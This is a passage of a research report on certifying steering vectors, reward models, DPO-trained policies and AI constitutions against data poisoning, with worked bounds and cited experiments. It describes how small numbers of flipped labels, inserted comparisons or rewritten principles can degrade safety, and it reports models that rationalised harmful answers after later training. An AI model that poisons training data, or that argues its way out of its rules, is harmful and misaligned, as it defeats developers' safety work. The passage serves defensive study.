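One way to close the gap is to measure which directions still steer the model. Anderson and colleagues turned their vectors towards random directions and found that steering still worked within a cone around the clean vector, then got worse as the angle grew. Results varied widely between trials. If every vector within 12 degrees gave acceptable answers, the clipping bound would be enough. But random trials test only a few of the directions available in thousands of dimensions, and an attacker might find a bad one that the trials missed.

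For a single choice between two tokens, the developer could calculate how sensitive the model is to the vector. Suppose that, with steering on, the model scores "Sorry" 3 points higher than "Sure", and that moving the vector by *B* changes this lead by at most 10 points. With 100 pairs, each replacement moves the vector by at most 0.02*B* and so changes the lead by at most 0.2 points. Fourteen replacements would change it by at most 2.8 points, which is not enough to reverse it.

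The slope at the current vector is easy to compute but gives only an approximation, and Venkatesh and Kurapath note that its error grows with the square of the steering strength. A proof requires a bound on the steepest slope anywhere within the attacker's reach, and such bounds become very loose over many layers.

With randomized smoothing, the developer adds Gaussian noise to the steering vector itself and does not need to analyse the layers. As with RAB's noise on training images, an answer that has a probability of 0.99 under the noise remains the most likely answer after any shift smaller than 2.33 standard deviations. To cover the shift of 0.1*B*, the standard deviation must be at least 0.043*B*. Confirming the probability with 99.9% confidence takes about 700 runs that all give that answer.

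That noise would probably overwhelm the steering, because its total length over 4,096 dimensions is about 2.7*B*, more than five times the length of the steering vector. Covering only one replacement in 100 would reduce the noise to about the vector's own length. A developer with some trusted data could also restrict the vector to a few dozen useful directions and add noise only along those. With 32 directions, the noise needed to cover five replacements would be about half as long as the vector, provided the restriction didn't shorten the vector much.

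Partition aggregation may be more practical. Each shard of pairs produces its own vector, and copies of the model, each steered by one vector, vote on a short answer, such as whether to refuse. The usual proof applies to that answer and doesn't require knowing how a vector affects the model. The copies can share the computation for the layers below the steered one.

Voting across shards works only if a few pairs are enough for a useful vector, and Braun's results suggest that they sometimes are. When each prompt began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and the model had not yet started its answer, vectors from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full dataset for most behaviours. At ten pairs per shard, a dataset of 800 pairs would give 80 vectors. A unanimous vote could then withstand up to 40 insertions or deletions if ties favour the original answer.

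Those vectors may agree so closely because their prompts share an instruction. Whoever wrote that instruction could then influence every shard at once, so the instruction would have to come from a trusted source. Nobody seems to have tested voting or noise as a certified defence for steering.

### When the clean vector is the problem

Any of these certificates would protect the result that clean data would have given, which may be poor. Braun found that, with clean data, steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

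Developers can partly predict which behaviours will respond to steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of each vector by the total variance of the activations within the two sets of answers. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered multiple-choice answers. A high ratio should also improve the clipping bound, because a long vector is harder to turn when the individual differences are not much longer than it is. The behaviours that respond best to steering are therefore probably the easiest to protect.

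The ratio doesn't measure whether the vector represents the intended behaviour, and an unbalanced dataset can make it represent something else even if every example is correct. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) showed this for ten concepts by comparing a balanced dataset with one of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. With the unbalanced dataset, the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector mostly represented the topic, as its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849.

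The proposed remedy keeps only directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. On the skewed data, it scored 0.543 and had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic, without using topic labels. But the other concepts' data helps determine which directions remain, so a certificate would have to count changes to that data too.

An attacker who controls which genuine examples enter the dataset could create such a skew deliberately. Checking each example for errors would not catch it, and a skew this strong would require far more changes than any of the budgets above allow. However, the 46% drop is for vectors measured from the average of all the concepts, not for the plain difference between paired answers. When both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, much of the topic should cancel out.

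## What can be guaranteed about a reward model or a policy trained on preferences?

An attacker's effect on a steering vector is fairly easy to bound because the vector is an average. Preference data shapes a model less directly. The developer fits a reward model to thousands of comparisons and then trains a language model to write answers that score well, or skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, because it determines how likely each answer is.

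### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their match results. It gives each answer a score *r*. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The predicted probability that a rater will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first response leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

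The developer next trains the policy π to earn high rewards without moving far from the starting model π₀. A setting β controls how much moving away costs. The ideal policy has a simple form:

π(*y*) is proportional to π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

With β = 0.1, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the other answers by about 2.7.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this formula around. Every policy is the ideal one for some reward, so the developer can replace *r*(*y*) in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) and train the policy on the comparisons. The loss for a comparison that A won is

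−log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

### How many comparisons an attacker needs

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and measured the effect of flipped labels. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, chosen for their effect on safety, lowered a one-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Flipping 5% in the same way lowered it to 71.8. Random flips had little effect, and the score was 92.8 with 5% of the labels flipped. The targeted flips left the model's score on ordinary chat almost unchanged, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed the loss of safety.

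Half a per cent of that dataset is about 510 comparisons. To withstand 510 flips, a vote over shards would need at least 1,020 reward models that all agree, each trained on about 100 comparisons.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a chosen target policy. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, or that policies are log-linear, meaning that an answer's log-probability is such a sum plus a normalising constant. They also assume that the attacker can write answers with any features.

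Their upper bounds on the number of added comparisons grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. These bounds show that this many comparisons are enough for an attack, but a cleverer attack might use fewer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the result as showing that the attacker needs that many, which an upper bound cannot establish.

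A guarantee requires a lower bound on the number of comparisons an attacker must add, and Nika and colleagues give one for DPO. Apart from rounding and a tolerance for near misses, the bound is λ*D*²/0.28 − *n*, where *D* is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and the starting model, λ is a penalty on moving away from the starting model, and *n* is the number of clean comparisons. With λ = 1 and *D* = 10, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs at least about 360 comparisons. If 1,000 clean ones already exist, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, because it allows for the clean comparisons already favouring the target.

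*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a lower bound on the number of preference labels an attacker must flip to make the learner settle on a target policy. Let *G* be the length of the clean data's loss gradient at that policy. The learner stays there only if the flips cancel this gradient. Each flip can cancel at most 2β of its length, so the attacker needs at least *G*/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and *G* = 5, that is 25 flips.

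This bound, like a validity certificate for text, applies to one specified outcome. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer to one prompt would accept any of the many policies that give it, so the developer would have to find the smallest *G* among them.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The Bradley–Terry model also ranks language models on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

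Surprising results have the most influence. Each vote pulls on the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the current scores give to the opposite outcome, so an upset pulls with nearly full strength, while a win by a strong favourite barely moves the scores.

The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, was much more robust. The search had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions explain the difference. The gap between the leading models may also contribute, since close rankings were easier to overturn.

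Checking every small set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate each vote's influence from the slope of the scores. They remove the most influential votes and refit the model exactly. If the ranking changes, this proves it is fragile. If it doesn't, removing another set of the same size might still change it, because the estimate can miss combinations of votes. Removing 92 votes changed the MT-bench ranking, but for the same reason, removing fewer might be enough.

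A true lower bound has to account for every possible set of changes. The mixed-integer programs used to certify simple classifiers do this exactly, but only for small problems. If the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, a looser bound takes almost no computation. This bound extends the earlier argument about logistic-regression probes, because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features.

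As before, the developer penalises large weights with strength λ. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, the vectors of two answers differ by at most 2. This doubles both the most a flipped label can move the weights and the most that movement can change the gap between two answers' scores, so flipping one of *n* labels changes any gap by at most 4/(λ*n*).

With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, each flip changes a gap by at most 0.04, so an answer that leads by one point is guaranteed to keep its lead after up to 24 flips. With 1,000 comparisons, the guarantee covers only two flips.

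### Why near-unanimous preferences are a weak point

The penalty matters because Bradley–Terry scores can be very sensitive without one. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies the model's predictions for two answers that nobody compared directly. If people compared A with C and C with B, the model multiplies the odds from those two comparisons to get the odds that A beats B.

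Suppose A beat C in 99 of 100 comparisons, and C beat B in two of 100. The odds that A beats B are 99 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If an attacker flips one of A's wins, A has 98 wins against C, and the probability falls to 50%. If the attacker instead flips A's only loss, A has won all 100 comparisons with C. The best-fitting gap between A and C is then infinite, and the model assigns a probability of 100% to A beating B.

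Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect on Llama 3 8B, which they trained by DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, and they varied how often the second was preferred to the third. Fairly small changes in the data could change the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%, including preferences between animals not compared in the training data. Some of these changes occurred outside the range that the theory predicts. They suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be the cause.

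Annotators are likely to agree almost unanimously on many safety comparisons, because few would prefer instructions for a nerve agent to a refusal. The developer can weaken those preferences with a penalty or keep them and accept the sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli think keeping them may be reasonable for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow area. They also show that ranking three or more answers at once reduces the sensitivity, although such data costs more to collect.

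### Removing the most influential comparisons in advance

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence called Trim-K. It relies on the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a preference label always changes that comparison's push on the policy by the same amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. Suppose the policy gives a 70% probability to the recorded verdict that A beat B. Training on this comparison pushes towards A with a strength of 0.3. If an attacker has flipped the label, training pushes towards B with a strength of 0.7. The two pushes are in opposite directions, so the flip changes the push by exactly 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

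Flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, β*v*, where *v* is the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can calculate the length of this shift, called the impact score, before training. This score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker who changes only labels cannot influence it. Trim-K removes the *K* comparisons with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand, and trains on the rest.

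Let *S* be the sum of the removed scores and δ the highest score that remains. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the one for the full clean dataset of *N* comparisons by at most

(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*).

The first term is the harm from discarding genuine comparisons. The second is the largest effect that *K* flips among the remaining comparisons can have.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, β is 1, the ten highest scores are all 1.5 and the next is 1. For *K* = 10, the bound is 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035. Without any defence, ten flips can shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N*, or 0.015. Trim-K's bound is always larger than the undefended one because it consists of *S*/*N* plus two more terms. Discarding the comparisons may change the gradient by much less than the bound allows, in which case trimming does help, but the developer cannot calculate the actual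 change without the clean labels.

Dividing the gradient bound by μ, the curvature of the loss, gives a bound on how far the final parameters can move, for any number of training steps. The change in the policy, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), is at most half the square of that distance. These results assume that training stays within some distance *R* of the starting model, because farther away the loss flattens and μ approaches zero.

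In the example, with the 384 features from Yang and colleagues' experiments, μ is at most 1/(4 × 384), or about 0.00065, so the bound on the parameters is at least 54. The assumption already keeps the clean and attacked models within 2*R* of each other, so a bound of 54 would be tighter only if *R* were above 27. With *R* that large, μ would be almost zero and the bound very large. Adding a penalty λ raises the curvature to μ + λ but also adds up to λ*R* to the gradient error.

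The method performed better in experiments than its bounds suggest. Yang and colleagues used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | Method | Divergence from the clean policy |
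|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-impact comparisons | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| | Soft version | 0.064 |
| Steers towards a chosen policy | DPO with a penalty | 0.130 |
| | Trim-K with a penalty | 0.118 |
| | Soft version with a penalty | 0.123 |

The soft version gives the highest-impact comparisons less weight instead of removing them. The large improvement came against an attack on the same comparisons that Trim-K discards. Certificates assume that the attacker knows about the defence, and such an attacker would choose other comparisons. Trim-K reduced the divergence by only 9% against the targeted attack. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the information lost through trimming and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

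The theorems do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a language model's features as well as the weights on them. Flipping a comparison then shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the model's current parameters, so the developer cannot rely on a single ranking of the comparisons throughout training. Yang and colleagues also tried small nonlinear policies, but call those experiments preliminary and leave guarantees for such policies to future work.

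Trimming may also work poorly on safety data. The features of a refusal probably differ a lot from those of dangerous instructions, so Trim-K could remove many of the comparisons that teach the model to refuse.

### The median of several reward models

Partition aggregation also works for reward models if the developer takes the median of the models' scores instead of a vote. A vote needs a short list of possible answers, but a reward is a number, and 21 models will rarely give exactly the same one. Unlike an average, the median can't be moved arbitrarily far by a few extreme scores.

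Suppose a developer trains 21 reward models on separate shards of the preference data and sorts their scores for one answer, so that the median is the 11th score. An attacker who corrupts three of the models can at worst move three scores from one end of the list to the other, so the new median lies between the 8th and 14th clean scores. If those scores are −2.3 and −1.6, no three insertions or deletions in the preference data can push the median reward outside that range.

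*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this idea to certify predictions of any numerical quantity. The developer sets an upper limit on the score and counts the models that score at or below it. With 21 models, the certified radius is that count minus 11. If 18 of them score a harmful answer at zero or less, its median reward stays at or below zero despite any seven changes.

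Hammoudeh and Lowd also drop the assumption that one poisoned example fully controls a model, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues later did for flipped labels. Suppose 14 of the 21 scores are below the limit and each takes at least three changes to push above it. The attacker has to push up four scores, which takes at least 12 changes, so the radius rises from 3 to 11.

If a dataset contains ratings instead of comparisons, the developer can take the median rating of similar answers without training any models. With the 21 nearest rated answers, the radius is again the number of ratings below the limit minus 11, because each poisoned answer can push a genuine one out of the group. Poisoned answers cannot do this if the developer instead uses every rated answer within a fixed distance. When 14 of 21 ratings are below the limit, this raises the radius from 3 to 6. In tests on standard datasets, Hammoudeh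 and Lowd's methods certified up to half of the predictions against corruption of 1% of the training data, and up to 30% of predictions against corruption of 4%.

Taking the median score across several reward models trained on comparisons is meaningless, a problem ordinary regression does not have, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores carry information. One model may score every answer to a prompt around 5 and another around −5. The developer can fix this by subtracting each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt, such as a standard refusal, provided the reference text comes from a trusted source.

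The models could also vote on each pair of answers. This would work for a single choice, but the votes may not produce a consistent ranking, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Splitting general preference data 21 ways is feasible. HelpSteer3-Preference would give each model about 1,900 comparisons. A set of 1,000 safety comparisons would give each model about 48, which may be too few for the models to agree closely. If they don't, the gap between the 8th and 14th scores would be wide.

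### Feedback that arrives while the attacker watches

All these certificates assume a fixed dataset. Many developers keep updating their models with feedback from users, which lets an attacker see the effect of one poisoned rating before choosing the next. Suppose a system estimates an answer's average rating by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new rating. An attacker who wants to distort the estimate can wait until chance has pushed it too high and then submit high ratings.

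Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a certificate for this situation. Each new item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, such as 2%, and the attacker can see everything the learner has done so far. The developer looks for a function *V* of the model's parameters θ such that, for every θ and every item the attacker could submit,

loss(θ) + average of *V*(θ′) − *V*(θ) ≤ *C*,

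where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update. Over many updates, each *V*(θ′) cancels against the *V*(θ) of the next step, so the long-run average loss is at most *C*. Like the barrier functions for simulated training runs, *V* summarises how close the model is to trouble. But here the inequality covers every permitted attack instead of a sample of them.

Bose and colleagues applied this to a reward model that predicts helpfulness or correctness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features from BERT, an older language model. Some choices of learning rate and penalty made the model far more vulnerable than others, both according to the certificate and under real attacks, so the certificate can guide those choices before any attack happens.

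The guarantee limits the long-run average loss, not the score of any particular answer. It also depends on the distribution of honest feedback, which a developer rarely knows in advance, so Bose and colleagues choose the settings using related datasets. They leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

### From reward to policy

A reward model affects users mainly through the policy that the developer trains on it, and most of the guarantees above do not extend to that policy. The median certificate covers answers the developer already has, but policy training generates new ones and shifts the policy towards those that score highest.

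The 14th clean score may be close to the median for ordinary answers but far above it for strange ones, on which the 21 models disagree. An attacker who controls three models can raise the rewards of those strange answers, and training will tend to push the policy towards them. Xu and Kankanhalli cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles of reward models reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it.

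Certifying the rewards of the finished policy's answers does not certify the policy, because training on different comparisons would have taken a different path and produced other answers. If every reward used during training were a yes-or-no vote with a radius of at least *r*, and training were deterministic, then changing up to *r* comparisons would leave the whole path the same. But policy training may use hundreds of thousands of rewards, and one uncertified vote would invalidate the proof.

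Developers can avoid the search by choosing among finished answers. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes, say, 16 answers, and the reward model picks one. If the language model was not trained on the preference data, poisoning that data cannot change the 16 candidates, and the shard models can vote among them as they would among a classifier's labels. A refusal that wins by 16 votes to 5 has a radius of 5. This method takes more computation for every answer and cannot help if all 16 candidates are harmful. A guarantee can also cover the whole process if developers train a complete policy on each shard and vote on the policies' text, as Ghitu and Wicker do.

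If a reward model is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers a policy trained on its scores, because nothing computed from a private result can reveal more about the data than the result itself. Suppose the developer trains the reward model with pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and never uses the preference data again, including its prompts. If the whole process would give a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 on clean data, ten insertions or deletions can raise this to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. The difficulty is again the amount of noise that a small dataset requires.

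For a reward model that is a weighted sum of trusted, fixed features, a bound on the weights also covers every answer the search could find. The following illustrative calculation uses the formulas above and is not a published result. Flipping *r* labels changes the gap between any two answers' scores by at most 4*r*/(λ*n*). In the formula for the ideal policy, this multiplies the probability of an answer by at most e^(4*r*/(λ*n*β)). The table uses λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

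| Comparisons | Largest increase from 1 flip | Largest increase from 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 times | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 1.5 times | 55 times |
| 100,000 | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |

If the ideal policy trained on clean data would give an answer with probability one in a million, that probability stays below two in a million after ten of 100,000 comparisons are flipped. With only 1,000 comparisons, ten flips could in principle make the answer almost certain. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so a guarantee for a real policy would also need a bound on the approximation error.

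Theorists have also bounded how much expected reward the learned policy loses compared with the best policy. Nika and colleagues point to algorithms for corrupted preference data by Mandal and colleagues (2024) and Chowdhury and colleagues (2024). Such bounds apply to the policy itself, so they do not depend on which answers the search finds.

However, Yang and colleagues note that most such work deals with random errors or shifts in the data, not strategically chosen flips. A limit on average loss, like a limit on a classifier's average error, also lets an attacker concentrate the damage on a few dangerous prompts.

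## What could a guarantee mean for a written constitution?

A developer can get preference labels from a language model instead of people by writing a constitution and having the model apply its principles to thousands of answers. People may then have to write and protect only a page of text, but each line has far more influence than a single training example.

### How a text becomes training data

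Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, for which they wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A model answered each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful content, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time in light of a randomly drawn principle. The rewritten answers became fine-tuning data. For each prompt, a model then judged which of two answers better fitted another randomly drawn principle, and these judgements became training data for a reward model.

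Recent methods use the constitution's text at more stages. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions of five rules. Claude models wrote documents describing the rules, as well as questions to which the rules applied. gpt-oss-20b answered these questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers kept only the answers consistent with it. In a final round of training, another Claude model compared new answers with the constitution and set the reward.

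*Constitutional adapters* (2026) generated training text from Claude's constitution, which has 39 sections. The full constitution guided drafting, rewriting and scoring, while one relevant section guided each response. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a constitution as the guidelines for annotating pretraining data.

### How far one edit spreads

If a model draws each of 16 principles equally often, each principle decides about 6% of the 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400. An attacker could affect all of those comparisons by rewriting one sentence. Ghitu and Wicker's largest certificate for a language model covers about 0.5% of the training examples, and their certificates for preference training cover at most nine changes.

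The rewriting stage spreads the edit further. With four draws per prompt, the chance that the altered principle comes up at least once is 1 − (15/16)^4, or about 23%. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so a bad early rewrite can affect the later ones.

Khursheed and colleagues' method puts the whole constitution in the prompt for every answer, and the judge compares every new answer with it. One edit can therefore affect every answer, with no random draw to limit the damage. In *Constitutional adapters*, an edit to one of the 39 sections would directly affect about 2.6% of the responses if the sections came up equally often, but it could also affect the rest through the steps that use the full text.

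A new sentence about honesty may make no difference to a verdict about weapons, so not every affected example will change. But Khursheed and colleagues show that a single rule can produce a new behaviour. One of their five rules was to prefer six listed cheeses over six others, a preference that gpt-oss-20b did not have. After training, the models almost always picked the listed cheeses. An attacker who slipped in a rule on a more serious subject might also succeed, at least if no other rule opposed it.

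A flaw in a published constitution can also reach other developers. Anthropic allows anyone to use its constitution for any purpose. *Constitutional adapters* generated data from it, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took close inspiration from it.

### Letting the principles vote

A more useful budget counts altered principles instead of altered examples. None of the methods above has such a certificate, and the voting schemes below are illustrations devised for this report, not published results. The nearest published idea is in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which suggests averaging each verdict over all the principles instead of drawing one, but leaves this to future work because it would take a lot of computing.

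Suppose a judge model compares a refusal with a compliant answer once for each principle, with only that principle in its prompt. Each time, it votes for one of the answers or reports that the principle does not apply. The answer with more votes wins, and ties go to the refusal. The table shows possible votes under a constitution of seven principles, one of which favours being as helpful as possible.

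| Request | Votes to refuse | Votes to comply | Does not apply | Insertions or deletions tolerated | Rewritten principles tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a nerve agent | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A stranger's home address | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A notice with a false election date | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Inserting or deleting a principle changes the lead by at most one vote, and rewriting one changes it by at most two. Deleting any one principle would therefore not change the refusals to the first two requests. Only one principle supports the refusal to write the false election notice, so deleting that principle would end the refusal.

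The guarantee requires the votes to be independent. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) saved computation by asking a model to judge a comparison under several principles in one prompt, so an altered principle could influence the votes of the others. Bai and colleagues' labels had a similar weakness, because the judge's prompt also contained worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle.

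Some principles make sense only together, such as a rule and its exception. A developer could keep these together by dividing the constitution into groups and giving each group one vote. With 16 principles in five groups, a unanimous verdict would stand even if an attacker rewrote any two principles.

### When only one principle covers a case

Voting works best when the principles overlap. Kundu and colleagues tested a constitution of nine wordings of one idea, doing what is best for humanity. If all nine favoured the same answer, rewriting any four would not change the majority verdict. Many of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles were also similar.

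If the refusal to write the false election notice depends on one principle, no voting scheme can protect that refusal. If the judge should refuse when the principle is present and comply when it is absent, deleting the principle must change the verdict, so the certified radius is zero by definition. Giving the principle more votes would not help, because an attacker who rewrote it would control those votes too.

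A developer could rely on general principles that apply to almost everything, but they give less control. Kundu and colleagues compared reward models trained on their general constitution with one trained on principles written against specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. The models trained on the general constitution did nearly as well on some traits, but they preferred the better answer only about 60% of the time when the trait was insistence on the AI's own identity. The general constitution also seemed to work only at the largest of five model sizes, 175 billion parameters.

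Shortening a constitution can remove overlap that would be valuable in a vote. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 and kept strong results on safety benchmarks, so the original 58 were probably quite redundant.

Khursheed and colleagues tested the effect of leaving one rule out of a constitution. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and found that models trained on a constitution learned this behaviour more slowly. Leaving out the rule against harm made little difference to the slowdown. They tested only one rule and one kind of later training, so the result does not guarantee that every rule can be left out safely.

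Developers can also add overlap deliberately. If three people independently wrote a rule against election misinformation, the vote on the false notice would be 3 to 1 and would survive one rewrite. This would not stop an attacker who can edit the whole file. Defending against that attack calls for signatures and review.

### From certified verdicts to a reward model

A developer can combine voting over principles with voting over shards. Suppose the developer labels 182,831 comparisons by a vote of 16 principles, and 99.9% of the labels survive any one rewrite. One rewritten principle can then change at most 183 labels instead of 11,400. If the developer splits the comparisons into 366 shards of about 500 each and trains a reward model on each shard, a unanimous vote of those models can withstand 183 flipped labels, provided ties favour the original verdict.

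This takes 16 judgements per comparison, or about 2.9 million in total. The answers being compared must also come from a model that the constitution has not influenced. Bai and colleagues' answers came from the model they had already fine-tuned on rewritten answers, so an altered principle would have changed the answers as well as the labels. Kundu and colleagues avoided this problem by skipping that fine-tuning stage.

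The labels may also be less informative. When the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, Bai and colleagues got much better results from probabilities, such as 70% for one answer, than from all-or-nothing labels. But if the probabilities were averaged over the principles, changing one principle would slightly change almost every label, and each of those would count as an altered label in the shard vote.

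### What an organised minority could change

When many people contribute to a constitution, a developer can count contributors, just as it can count annotators. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

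This score makes it hard for one group to impose its views, but it gives each group a veto. Suppose 100 people from the larger group and 40 from the smaller one have voted on a statement, and 95% of each group agree, giving a score of 0.90. Ten extra votes against it in the smaller group lower that group's agreement to 76% and the score to 0.722, just below the cut-off. These numbers are realistic, because participants voted on an average of 34 statements each. A coordinated minority could bring any statement's score to zero if it voted differently enough for the software to treat it as a separate group.

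Getting a statement into the constitution is harder, because both groups have to support it. However, Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, so pushing one statement out makes room for another. The researchers also removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions. A guarantee that holds up to some number of dishonest voters would not cover those decisions.

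A simpler voting rule would give a large certified radius. Suppose 1,000 people all vote on a statement, and it passes if at least half support it. If 700 support it, replacing any 200 voters cannot change the result. That is 20% of the contributors, a much larger share than most training-data certificates allow, because no model has to learn from the votes.

Other ways of collecting principles may be easier to manipulate. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had a model split people's written views into separate principles, then grouped similar ones. They chose five of their ten final principles by how closely the statements in each group matched, not by how many people had made them. They intended each group to represent at least three statements, so three nearly identical submissions, perhaps all from one person, might be enough to get a principle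 chosen. They say developers should check such a constitution with the people it is meant to represent before using it.

Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from small sets of preference comparisons (65 in one experiment). They had a model propose principles that might explain each comparison, then ranked the principles by the number of comparisons each predicted correctly minus the number it got wrong. Flipping one comparison changes a principle's score by at most two, so it changes the gap between two principles by at most four. If every selected principle leads every rejected one by at least ten points, no two flips can change the selection. This holds only if the list of candidates is fixed in advance, because in the actual method a poisoned comparison can also add candidates.

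In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public process in which 1,000 citizens propose rules and a committee of 50 decides. Half the committee were developers, whom they assumed to be honest. The process withstood the attacks in at least 95% of runs with up to 55% bad actors proposing harmful rules, or up to 80% bad actors flooding the committee with false disputes.

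These figures are not certificates, because they depend on the attacks that Beltoft and colleagues chose to simulate and on assumed error rates. A run counted as successful even if up to 10% of the adopted rules were harmful, and an attacker may need only one. Almost all the adopted rules in the median run were harmful when at least 75% of citizens were bad actors and developers held only a quarter of the seats.

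### The model that interprets the principles

A vote over principles does not protect against a compromised judge model, because the same model produces every vote. *Constitutional adapters* used a single model, Claude Opus 5, to write, rewrite and score its data. As with models that write training data, a majority vote of three independently trained judges would tolerate only one compromised judge.

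Even an honest judge has to decide what a vague principle means. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to human judges and their training data to precedent. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model's idea of what is good for humanity will depend on its pretraining data and is likely to vary by language and era. Someone who poisoned that data could change how the model interprets a principle without editing the principle's text.

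Models also differ in how closely they follow principles that conflict with their training. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human preferences and extracted a constitution from the reversed set. With this constitution, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. A judge that follows unusual principles closely is useful to the developer, but it will also follow an attacker's principles more closely.

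The trained model also has to interpret the constitution, and later training can change its interpretation. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering the disguised harmful requests, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. In 92% of those cases, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore their earlier refusal rate. Nobody had altered the constitution, so a certificate for its text would still have been valid.

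## Does an unchanged output mean safe behaviour, and what else can protect a small dataset?

A certificate can show that poisoning did not change an answer, but the developer still has to find out whether the answer is safe. Even a model that answers every test prompt safely may fail on prompts that nobody tested.

### Large radii from learning nothing

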